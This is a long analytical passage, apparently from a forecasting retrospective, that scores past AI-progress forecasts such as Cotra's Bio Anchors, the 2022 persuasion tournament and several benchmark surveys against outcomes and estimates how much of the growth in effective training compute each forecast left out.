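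All of that evidence pointed to faster progress than Cotra assumed, or at the slowest about as fast. She deliberately lengthened the halving time to two to three years, for these reasons:

- The studies covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly.
- Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could test which changes made training one cheaper. Progress would have to come indirectly, through methods developed for other tasks.
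- Such a model might need separate advances in language, vision and movement, and halving its cost might require progress on all of them.

The adjustment looked reasonable, and Cotra wrote that many readers would want to change it, but it turned out to be in the wrong direction. It was also the smaller part of the mistake. The vision study's halving time of 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year, and going from 30% to 68% closes only 31% of the gap to threefold a year, measured in orders of magnitude. The other 69% of the gap was already present in the vision study's estimate. In the rough version of the model, using 68% would have moved the date from 2051 to 2044.

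Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and Erdil and Besiroglu later found that efficiency improves more slowly on easy targets than on hard ones. Hernandez and Brown, Cotra's main source, had also reported faster gains for some transformers and game-playing systems, which hinted that the vision figure might not apply to other tasks. But Cotra had no comparable study of language models to use instead. Ho and colleagues published theirs four years later.

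Cotra's forecast included the transformer's successors and improvements in data in an aggregate rate of progress, which proved too low. She also mentioned a separate type of progress, breakthroughs that could make an impossible training run feasible. The forecast had no separate term for gains from reasoning training and inference compute.

### Would a range have helped?

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. In a passage Alexander quotes, he also argued more generally that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a wide distribution for the compute that transformative AI would need, but single numbers for the halving times for price and algorithms. The model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's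 median forecast.

Even if Cotra had used a range from the studies she cited, it would not have covered threefold annual progress. The halving times in those studies, 13 to 36 months, correspond to improvements of 90% and 26% a year. In the rough model, these rates give dates of 2042 and 2052, while threefold progress gives 2036. To include that date, Cotra would have had to allow for progress faster than any of the trends in her evidence. Hobbhahn was right that fixed values hid uncertainty, but a range based on the research published by 2020 would still have left out some of that uncertainty.

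### One or two parameters

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model rested on the assumption that Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, even a very expensive way of building AI eventually becomes affordable, and the anchors only determine when. Nostalgebraist also noted in passing how little research lay behind the algorithm forecast. Alexander concludes that Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's Law, which ended up mattering little, but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two casually chosen numbers.

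The rough model shows why growth rates have so much leverage:

| Change to the forecast | Date reached |
|---|---|
| None | 2051 |
| Transformative AI needs ten times less compute | 2048 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 2036 |
| Physical compute grows fourfold a year | 2037 |
| Both measured rates | 2031 |

An error in a growth rate compounds every year, unlike an error in the amount of compute needed, which enters the calculation once. Threefold annual progress is only 2.3 times as fast as 1.3-fold, but after ten years the difference grows to a factor of more than 4,000.

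Alexander goes further and says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. The table supports this only loosely, since correcting physical compute alone helps almost as much. The anchors were also less harmless than he suggests. He argues that the highest and lowest cancel out, leaving an average near the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. Yet moving from a one-second horizon to a one-year horizon adds 7.5 orders of magnitude, or 19 years at Cotra's rates. The anchors mattered little only because their average happened to fall near the most plausible one, and Alexander can't tell whether that was skill or luck.

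He also cites METR's time horizons as evidence against the shortest anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't transformative. That inference is shaky because Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, while METR's is the time a person needs for a task. Models trained largely to predict the next token, which is about as short as an example can be, can now do tasks that take people hours.

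### Yudkowsky and the next paradigm

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a new paradigm could make the compute figures irrelevant. He also argued that if current methods would produce transformative AI only in the 2050s, researchers would have three decades to find better ones, and would probably succeed. He concluded that transformative AI should come sooner than Cotra's date whether or not deep learning worked quickly.

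This reasoning got the direction right, but Alexander thinks Cotra did better on the mechanism. He sees only two bends in the trends: the faster growth of training compute from about 2010, which Cotra had already taken into account, and the jump in time horizons around 2024, when developers began to use much more inference compute. He considers the second too small to count as a new paradigm.

Yudkowsky replied that he had also meant changes less drastic than replacing deep learning. The original dialogue supports this, giving better mixture-of-experts methods as an example of a modest change that would upset the forecast if it halved costs faster than every two years. In his view, reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning was such a change. He says he discussed the idea with the AI researcher Paul Christiano in the 2010s and left it out of his critique to avoid drawing attention to it.

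The record supports part of each position. At a threefold yearly improvement, compute requirements halve every seven or eight months, so Yudkowsky's condition was met several times over. But most of that measured improvement came before reasoning training, from a series of changes that a trend term can represent. Ho and Berg estimated a tenfold gain for early reasoning models, which is one order of magnitude out of twelve. At Cotra's rates, that gain equals about two and a half years of progress, too little to explain a forecast that was off by two decades. Later gains from reasoning training have probably been larger, and they are still growing.

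Yudkowsky's argument also gave no rate. A reader in 2021 could have concluded from it that 2050 was too late, but could not have told whether to expect 2025 or 2045. Cotra's model gave a specific wrong answer, and Crox could find where it went wrong because Cotra had written down each input.

### Did the method fail?

Alexander finds the episode encouraging. He argues that Cotra chose a sensible structure, predicted the growth in computing, and missed mainly because of one input that she had flagged as weak. Other critics reject this defence. They argue that rough estimates work when each guess is tied to something the forecaster understands. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But there is no reason to expect errors to cancel this way in guesses about the compute needed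 for an invention nobody understands. These critics think an anchor made up almost entirely of nematodes shows that the process for producing anchors was no longer tied to the question, and that averaging it with other anchors hid the problem.

The evidence so far can't settle this because it covers only half of the model. Five years of data have tested the growth rates, but the same data would test any forecast that used the same three drivers, whether or not it relied on biology. The anchors can't be tested until someone builds transformative AI and counts the operations used to train it. In Crox's update of the model, current evidence replaced the anchors.

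Some readers of Alexander's essay suggested that Cotra may have unintentionally settled on inputs that gave a respectable date, and would have adjusted something else if the algorithm term had been higher. They point to the 2022 revision, which made several changes, all towards the shorter timelines that were becoming common around her. None of these changes was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replies that Cotra had little room to choose, since there was only one suitable study and even its unadjusted figure gives a date that now looks too late. This answers the objection for the algorithm term, but not for the anchors, where she could choose from values spanning several orders of magnitude.

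## Short-range forecasts scored against outcomes

Many forecasts had earlier deadlines than Cotra's, and those deadlines have passed. Most of them name a date and either a test score or a sum of money, so they are easy to score. It is harder to tell whether a forecast was wrong because it left out a factor or because it misjudged how fast an included factor would change, especially because several forecasters started from outdated figures, which can look like either mistake.

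### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk. They argued in teams and could revise their forecasts until the end of October. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

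Four of those questions concerned what AI systems could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
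| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants were too optimistic about some technologies. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air that year was 32 times too high.

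The Olympiad result is the clearest case of progress from a factor missing from the forecasts. The systems that reached gold level were language models with reasoning training, which few forecasters gave any weight in 2022. More training compute alone would probably not have brought a model without that training to gold level by 2025. Progress on QuALITY is harder to attribute, because larger models and techniques for handling long inputs both help with it.

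Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median showed no sign of outperforming the trend rule. These comparisons cover all the resolved questions, many about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the four questions in the table.

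### Money and chips

Tournament participants also forecast the inputs to AI, with 31 or 32 superforecasters answering each question. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Epoch AI's estimates had already passed that by 2023, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. By the earlier calculation, Grok 4 used $300 million to $530 million of chip time in 2025. If costs grew 3.5-fold in a year, the 2024 figure would be about $86 million to $151 million, roughly two to four times the forecast.

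The longer-range forecasts look worse. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest run in 2050 was about $300 million, a level developers reached in 2025. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that this cost doubles every 8.4 years.

The question explicitly mentioned spending, so participants cannot have overlooked it, but they misjudged how fast it would grow. In their written arguments, many multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Some thought training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. Others argued that cheaper computing and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size, which assumed that developers would keep the savings. In fact, developers kept raising their budgets while computing got cheaper and methods improved.

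Forecasts could also be too early. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. The 2026 edition counts this as a miss, though the prediction later came true (State of AI Report, 2026). This forecast and another of nearly the same quantity, made about a year apart, differed by a factor of almost 30, and the actual figure fell between them. The report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and it attributes the misses more to timing than to direction.

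The superforecasters' median forecast for chips in 2024 was 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per dollar. Chips available in 2023 were already outside the forecast's 90% interval. Some participants had used old data and so predicted future prices above those at the time. The forecast trend was also too slow. The medians imply that the price of computing halves every 4.1 years, an improvement of 18% a year, while measured rates run from 30% to 50%.

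The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had. Their forecasts, which covered only image recognition, imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 1.6 years. When the Forecasting Research Institute ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Most of the delay came from the inputs for spending and chip prices.

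### A result on the day of the deadline

Jacob Steinhardt, whose group at Berkeley had created MATH, commissioned forecasts in August 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the best score on four tests by 30 June 2022:

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
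| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (pictures altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Low pay is probably not the whole explanation, although the average participant stood to earn only about $20 a question. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, around $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of passing 50.3% even by then.

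The 50.3% came from Minerva, which Google published on the day of the deadline. The previous best was about 7%, so the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic if Google had waited until 1 July.

Minerva's methods were a driver of progress missing from the Hypermind forecasts. When the forecasters answered, the only published results on MATH came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without chain-of-thought prompting. Google trained Minerva on a further 26 billion tokens of text relevant to mathematics, had it write out its steps, and took the most common of its many answers to each problem. A forecaster who knew the exact growth in training compute would still have had little reason to expect a sevenfold jump in the score.

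Some superforecasters in the persuasion tournament also seem to have missed the news about Minerva. In the first stage, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would pass 55% by 2024, although Minerva had already come close to that score. They later raised their forecasts, but the new forecasts were still too low.

That same month, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Minerva's methods were already known by then, so forecasters could take them into account without having to predict them.

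Steinhardt had also listed where he expected the gains on MATH to come from, which makes it possible to check his reasons. He later split a gain of about 18 points roughly as follows:

- A bigger model added 5 points, a better balance between model size and data 4, and more training data 2.
- Training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions added 8.
- Using less specialised mathematical text cost 1.

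He had named most of these sources but forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. He had thought that a better way of choosing among many answers might add 8 points or more. It added about 10 in the same research, but the question's rules excluded that result because it used forbidden training data. His forecast was accurate partly because the gains he left out offset those that fell short of his expectations.

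The Hypermind forecasters underestimated MMLU scores again in 2023. In July 2022 their median forecast was 72.5%, and Steinhardt remarked at the time that just combining two published advances should give about 74%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4% with five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning for the test. Most of that gain came from scaling up, which every forecaster knew about, so they misjudged how fast scaling would raise scores. The tournament's miss on MMLU probably has the same cause.

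### The date for a Millennium Prize problem

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI authors when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do them within a year if it chose to. About 250 people answered for each task. One task was to take a list of long-standing unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". (The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize.)

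Respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, but the unsolved problem was not among them. Its expected date in the survey's chart is after 2047, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task.

AI systems solved prominent open math problems in 2026. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) describes OpenAI's announcement in mid-May that its model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's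 most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, found with the company's model Claude.

The Riemann proof does not quite fit the survey's wording, because Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the way. The Navier–Stokes solution fits better, although another mathematician says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The Erdős conjecture was 80 years old, and resolving it arguably satisfied the wording by itself. Whichever result counts, the survey's date was at least two decades too late.

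Reasoning training explains some of this, since o1 appeared eleven months after the survey. But forecasters stayed cautious long after reasoning models were public. By November 2025, 230 people had answered the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) and together put the chance at 38%, a respectable forecast of an event that did happen. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes result, its median was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and some may not have updated their forecasts for a while. Still, peer review adds only a year or two, and the median was more than nine years away. Every important method was known by then, but those forecasters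 underestimated how quickly the methods would produce results.

The survey's dates also depended on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability by a given year. The first group put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Since wording alone can move a date by 17 years, a 20-year miss doesn't only reflect unexpected progress in AI.

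### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasts for 2025 did much better. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI helped score the results. The last column of the table shows the median respondent's expected rise divided by the actual rise.

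| Test | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

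Three of these starting points already include the first jump from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Respondents who knew this had to estimate one more year of progress from reasoning models, which is far easier than foreseeing that such models would drive progress. AI Digest added the o3 figures several weeks after the survey opened, so some people answered without them.

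The miss on Cybench had little to do with the drivers of AI progress. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because such scores would suggest dangerous hacking skills. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents reasoned that companies were training hard for the test and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the midpoint. Both points were sound, but the forecast was still too high. Even the problems that at least one of Epoch AI's tested models had ever solved made up only 87% of the test.

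Revenue was the largest miss. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the true starting figure. On a log scale, the old starting figure accounts for nearly half of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

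### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first months with reality. It found that, by its main measures, progress ran at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of the scenario would take 18 to 21 months.

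The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Taken one by one, the 15 numerical predictions have a mean grade of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. The authors were about right on computing power, the main input, but expected too much ability to come from it. For example, they predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%.

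Other gaps came from the forecasters' own figures. Their published graph of coding time horizons contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it. The scenario also overstated how much AI was speeding up AI research, mainly because the forecasters' early 2025 estimate of the effect was too high. They later lowered it. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.

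In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's October assessment of Anthropic implies that methods there were improving more than twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI's help, so Anthropic may have matched or passed the scenario on this measure. Time horizons are behind the forecast. In a typical run of the scenario's original model, AI completes three-week coding tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, while METR's November results put the best public models at about one working week, by the easier standard of 50%.

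### Two forecasts of 2026

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In it, companies fine-tune large transformers into chatbots that people pay to use, then spend hundreds of millions of dollars on single training runs. The scenario's largest run of 2024 takes about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If we start from Grok 4's training compute and assume fivefold growth a year, the largest run in mid-2024 would have taken about 10<sup>26</sup>, so Kokotajlo was within a factor of about two.

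In his 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo expected useful AI assistants in 2026, built by combining language models with the reinforcement learning used in game-playing systems. Reinforcement learning did turn language models into agents, though developers trained them more on mathematics and programming than on games. The scenario is the best evidence that someone in 2021 could identify post-training as a major driver of AI progress. Some of its dates were too late. It has AI matching expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

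Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, and in January 2026 she published predictions for the year. By early March, she already thought her forecast for the time horizon on software tasks was clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), written five months before the year's end, she says she decided that this prediction had failed too, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. Her time-horizon forecast extended a trend she knew well, so the error was most likely in the rate she assumed. Her results are also a reason for caution about track records, since her accuracy in one year did not carry over to the next.

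### Few questions with a common cause

Progress in language models drove the outcomes of all four AI questions in the persuasion tournament, so the questions were not independent tests. If they had been, the superforecasters' joint probability for the four outcomes would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about one in 32,000. The experts' would be one in 500, a factor of 65 in their favour. If instead a single cause, such as faster progress in general, decided all four questions, the joint probability could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities. That is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, which reduces the factor to 3.7. The true degree of dependence lies between these extremes, and four outcomes are too few to estimate it.

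Survey writers need questions whose answers will have changed by the deadline, so they pick tests that current models fail but that models a year or two later might pass. Companies then train their models for the popular ones. Underestimates on such tests probably overstate how far forecasters underestimated AI in general, because nobody scored them on the many tasks where little changed. MATH is a partial exception. When Steinhardt's group released it, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

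Test scores also have a ceiling, which hides the size of some errors. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified cannot rise much beyond 90%, so a forecaster who expected twice the true rate of progress could still miss by only a few points. Revenue has no such ceiling, which may be one reason the same respondents looked well informed about tests and badly informed about revenue.

Short-range accuracy has so far helped little in choosing between longer-term views. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. The two groups can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about their consequences. Participants' forecasts differ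 more on some of the tournament's unresolved questions. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while domain experts gave 9%.

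## How much of the progress earlier forecasts left out

The table shows how each main driver entered the calculations in four sets of forecasts. Passing mentions in the text don't count.

| Driver | Hardware extrapolations before 2012 | Expert poll, 2012–13 | Bio Anchors, 2020 | Persuasion tournament, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | Named | Named, without a rate | Named | Named at the wrong rate |
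| Higher spending | Absent | Absent | Named, at the wrong rate after 2025 | Named at the wrong rate |
| Longer runs | Absent | Absent | Aggregated | Aggregated |
| Transformer | Aggregated | Aggregated | Already in use | Already in use |
| Better data | Aggregated | Named, without a rate | Aggregated | Aggregated |
| RLHF | Absent | Absent | Aggregated | Absent |
| Reasoning training | Absent | Absent | Aggregated | Absent |
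| Inference compute | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The early hardware forecasts predicted hardware progress well. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* found prices in line with Moravec's extrapolation from the 1990s, although by 2009 Moravec had pushed his date back. He also assumed that programs would improve as fast as the computers they ran on, which loosely covers the transformer and better data.

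Leaving out higher spending was reasonable given the evidence at the time. The cost of AI researchers' computers fell from 1960 to 1990, which Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, attributes to lower funding. Anyone who extrapolated that trend would have expected budgets to shrink.

Some of the gaps in the poll come from the questionnaire. The full results on the PT-AI conference website list 17 options, none of which concerns money, training time, human feedback or thinking time.

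Cotra's term for algorithms covered anything that reduced the training compute needed for a transformative model, which in principle included RLHF and reasoning training. The tournament's questions about efficiency covered only image recognition, where neither method is used. None of the forecasts treated letting a model think longer as a way to make it more capable. Moravec did estimate the computing power needed to run a mind, but only at human speed.

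### A share for 2012

The table gives every driver the same weight, though some mattered far more than others. We can weigh them by asking how much of the growth in effective compute for language models up to 2023 a forecaster in 2012 would have predicted by extending two trends, one in chip prices and one in software.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training compute grew by 7 orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, which is another 4.3 orders of magnitude. The total is 11.3.

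Epoch AI found that leading chips have delivered about 30% more performance per dollar each year, after adjusting for inflation and including each chip's share of the server's cost. At that rate, computing becomes 18 times cheaper over eleven years, or 1.25 orders of magnitude.

The software trend is harder to estimate. Paul Christiano, quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, interpreted Grace's 2013 study as showing a halving every 13 to 36 months. That range gives between 3.7 and 10.2 halvings in eleven years.

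| Step | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 7.0 |
| Algorithmic progress, including better data | 4.3 |
| Total growth in effective compute | 11.3 |
| Covered by the chip trend (1.3<sup>11</sup> = 18) | 1.25 |
| Covered by the software trend (2<sup>3.7</sup> to 2<sup>10.2</sup>) | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Covered in all | 2.4 to 4.3 |
| Share of the total | 21% to 38% |

The forecaster would therefore have missed 62% to 79% of the growth. The largest part of this, 5.75 orders of magnitude or 51% of the total growth, is compute that cheaper chips can't explain. It came from higher spending and longer training runs, which the forecast left out. The other 11% to 28% came from software, which the forecast included but assumed would improve more slowly than it did.

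Using the actual growth of compute in the 2012 forecast raises the share of progress it covers to between 72% and 89%. So the forecaster's main error was in predicting budgets, and a better guess about inventions would have helped much less.

Spending can be separated from training time only roughly. Epoch AI fitted trends to leading models since 2018 and found that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and training time 1.53-fold. If training time had grown 1.53-fold a year since 2012, it would account for 2.0 orders of magnitude. At the slower rate implied by AlexNet's five or six days, it would account for 0.9. That leaves 3.7 to 4.9 orders of magnitude for spending, or 33% to 43% of all the growth. Even 3.7 is more than the largest possible miss on software, which is 3.2.

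Part of this remainder came from factors other than spending. For the 22 models with usable records, developers kept their chips about 10% busier each year, which would add up to 0.5 orders of magnitude over the period if that rate held throughout. Shorter number formats probably account for some of the rest. Spending is still the largest missing factor unless these corrections are large and the software trend was near the slow end of its range.

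### Other ways to do the sum

Christiano gave the range of 13 to 36 months as a summary years later, but Grace had reported very different rates for different fields. Programs for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, improved by 5% to 15% a year, or only 0.2 to 0.7 orders of magnitude over eleven years. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation problem, roughly doubled in speed every year, which gives 3.3 orders of magnitude over the same period. Grace warned that people had drawn attention to this field because it had improved so much. Even a forecaster who used the rate from this field, the fastest, would have predicted less than 4.3 orders of magnitude.

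A simpler approach is to apply Grace's headline ratio, which puts gains from software at 50% to 100% of gains from chips. If chips contributed 1.25 orders of magnitude, software adds another 0.6 to 1.25.

The figures in the main calculation also cover slightly different periods. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain only from 2014 to 2023, when compute grew by about 6 orders of magnitude. The next table shows the same calculation for that period and under several other assumptions.

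| Version | Total growth | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 11.3 | 2.4 to 4.3 | 21% to 38% |
| All figures from 2014 to 2023 | 10.3 | 1.9 to 3.5 | 19% to 34% |
| Grace's ratio for software | 11.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 | 17% to 22% |
| Chips improve 49% a year | 11.3 | 3.0 to 5.0 | 27% to 44% |
| Algorithmic progress of 3,360-fold, from experiments | 10.5 | 2.4 to 4.3 | 22% to 41% |
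| Only named inventions count | 11.3 | 1.25 | 11% |
| Only named inventions count, with 3,360-fold progress | 10.5 | 1.25 | 12% |

The 49% rate comes from Epoch AI's figures for recent chips, and extending it back to 2012 is generous. The experimental estimate barely changes the result, because compute makes up most of the total either way. Whitfill's full correction shrinks algorithmic progress to threefold but still gives a share of 23% if the forecaster gets credit only for progress that happened.

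The rule about names matters much more, because under it a forecast gets no credit for a trend in software unless the forecaster listed the inventions behind it, and nobody in 2012 could have listed the transformer. A lenient judge might still give credit for better data, since a third of the poll's respondents ticked large datasets. Patel and Han measured a gain from data of 1.51-fold a year after 2019, or 0.7 orders of magnitude by 2023, which would raise the share from 11% to 17%. But they measured the gain in test scores rather than loss, and the poll's option was about the size of datasets, not their quality.

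The strict rule is too demanding for most purposes. A forecast based on a software trend predicts how fast a field will solve its problems, and it can be right without anyone knowing the solutions. The rule is useful only for showing how little of the progress anyone could have described in advance.

### Did later forecasters leave out less?

By 2020 the transformer was in use, and Cotra's forecast included a term for spending. Her forecast accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in effective compute up to 2025, mostly because she predicted the size of that year's largest training run so closely.

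The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse, even though its questions covered spending, chip prices and algorithms. Their median forecasts imply yearly growth of about 9% in the cost of the largest run, 18% in computing per dollar and 54% in algorithmic efficiency. Together, these multiply effective compute by 1.97 a year, while the measured rate is about twelvefold. In orders of magnitude, the forecast covers 27% of the growth, which is within the range for the imaginary forecaster of 2012.

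Spending accounts for 46% of the superforecasters' shortfall and algorithms for 37%. Spending was still the largest source of error, even though it was now included as a driver and earlier forecasts had left it out. The comparison is a little unfair because the rates for spending and chips are averages up to 2050, and participants may have expected fast growth at first and slow growth later.

### If nobody had invented the transformer

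Part of the argument for attributing the transformer to a software trend is that researchers would have found something else without it. Attention was already common in translation systems by 2016, and many groups were looking for ways to train larger language models.

The xLSTM, a modern recurrent network, can beat transformers at equal training compute. This is some evidence that the transformer is not the only design that makes good use of a large compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left the xLSTM and other later variants out of their baseline.

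Without the transformer or any substitute for it, AI progress would have been delayed by only a few years. The transformer's gains of 77-fold at 2017 budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets equal roughly three and four years of growth in training compute, respectively. A substitute that arrived in 2020 would have shortened the delay.

The weakest point of this argument is the assumption that budgets would have kept growing. An ordinary LSTM leaves much of a chip idle, so developers might have had little reason to buy thousands of chips. A substitute also had to run well on many chips at once. The xLSTM's inventors could draw on years of transformer research, so we can infer little from its date about when a recurrent design that good would have appeared without transformers.

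The historical records don't resolve this either. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to models other than transformers, mostly recurrent networks, with some state-space models (a related family that also carries a running summary of the text). They estimated that the compute needed halved every 8.8 months, almost the same as for all models together. But the 95% interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months, which is too wide to show that recurrent networks were improving just as fast and includes the possibility that they were getting worse.

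Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate of progress by splitting the records at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the 2017 split but only slightly faster after the others. If the transformer had changed the rate, progress should also have been much faster after the 2018 split, since the paper introducing the transformer appeared in mid-2017. But the test could have missed a moderate change.

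On balance, the substitution argument justifies rejecting the strict rule for the transformer and returning to a range of about 20% to 40%. It can't justify a higher share, because the estimate already credits the software trend with everything it predicted.

### Old inventions at a larger scale

A second argument is that some of what is counted as algorithmic progress may come from training existing designs with far more compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If methods improved tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient. Yet the two designs are fairly similar, apart from changes such as mixture-of-experts and different versions of attention. Better data may explain part of the gap, and the additional compute may explain the rest.

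From their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms could have reduced the compute needed for training runs of 10<sup>16</sup> operations by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years. That factor of 20 is 1.3 orders of magnitude, close to the low end of what the 2012 forecaster would have expected from software. At 2023 budgets, their estimate is 3.5 orders of magnitude. By this rough calculation, the extra 2.2 orders of magnitude appeared only because training runs grew.

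Adding those 2.2 to the 5.75 from higher spending and longer runs gives 8.0 out of 10.5, or 76% of the growth. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction only moves this to 74% or 78%, but the estimate still depends on extending the curves far beyond the experiments. It also leaves out better data, which helps small models too, so including it would lower the figure.

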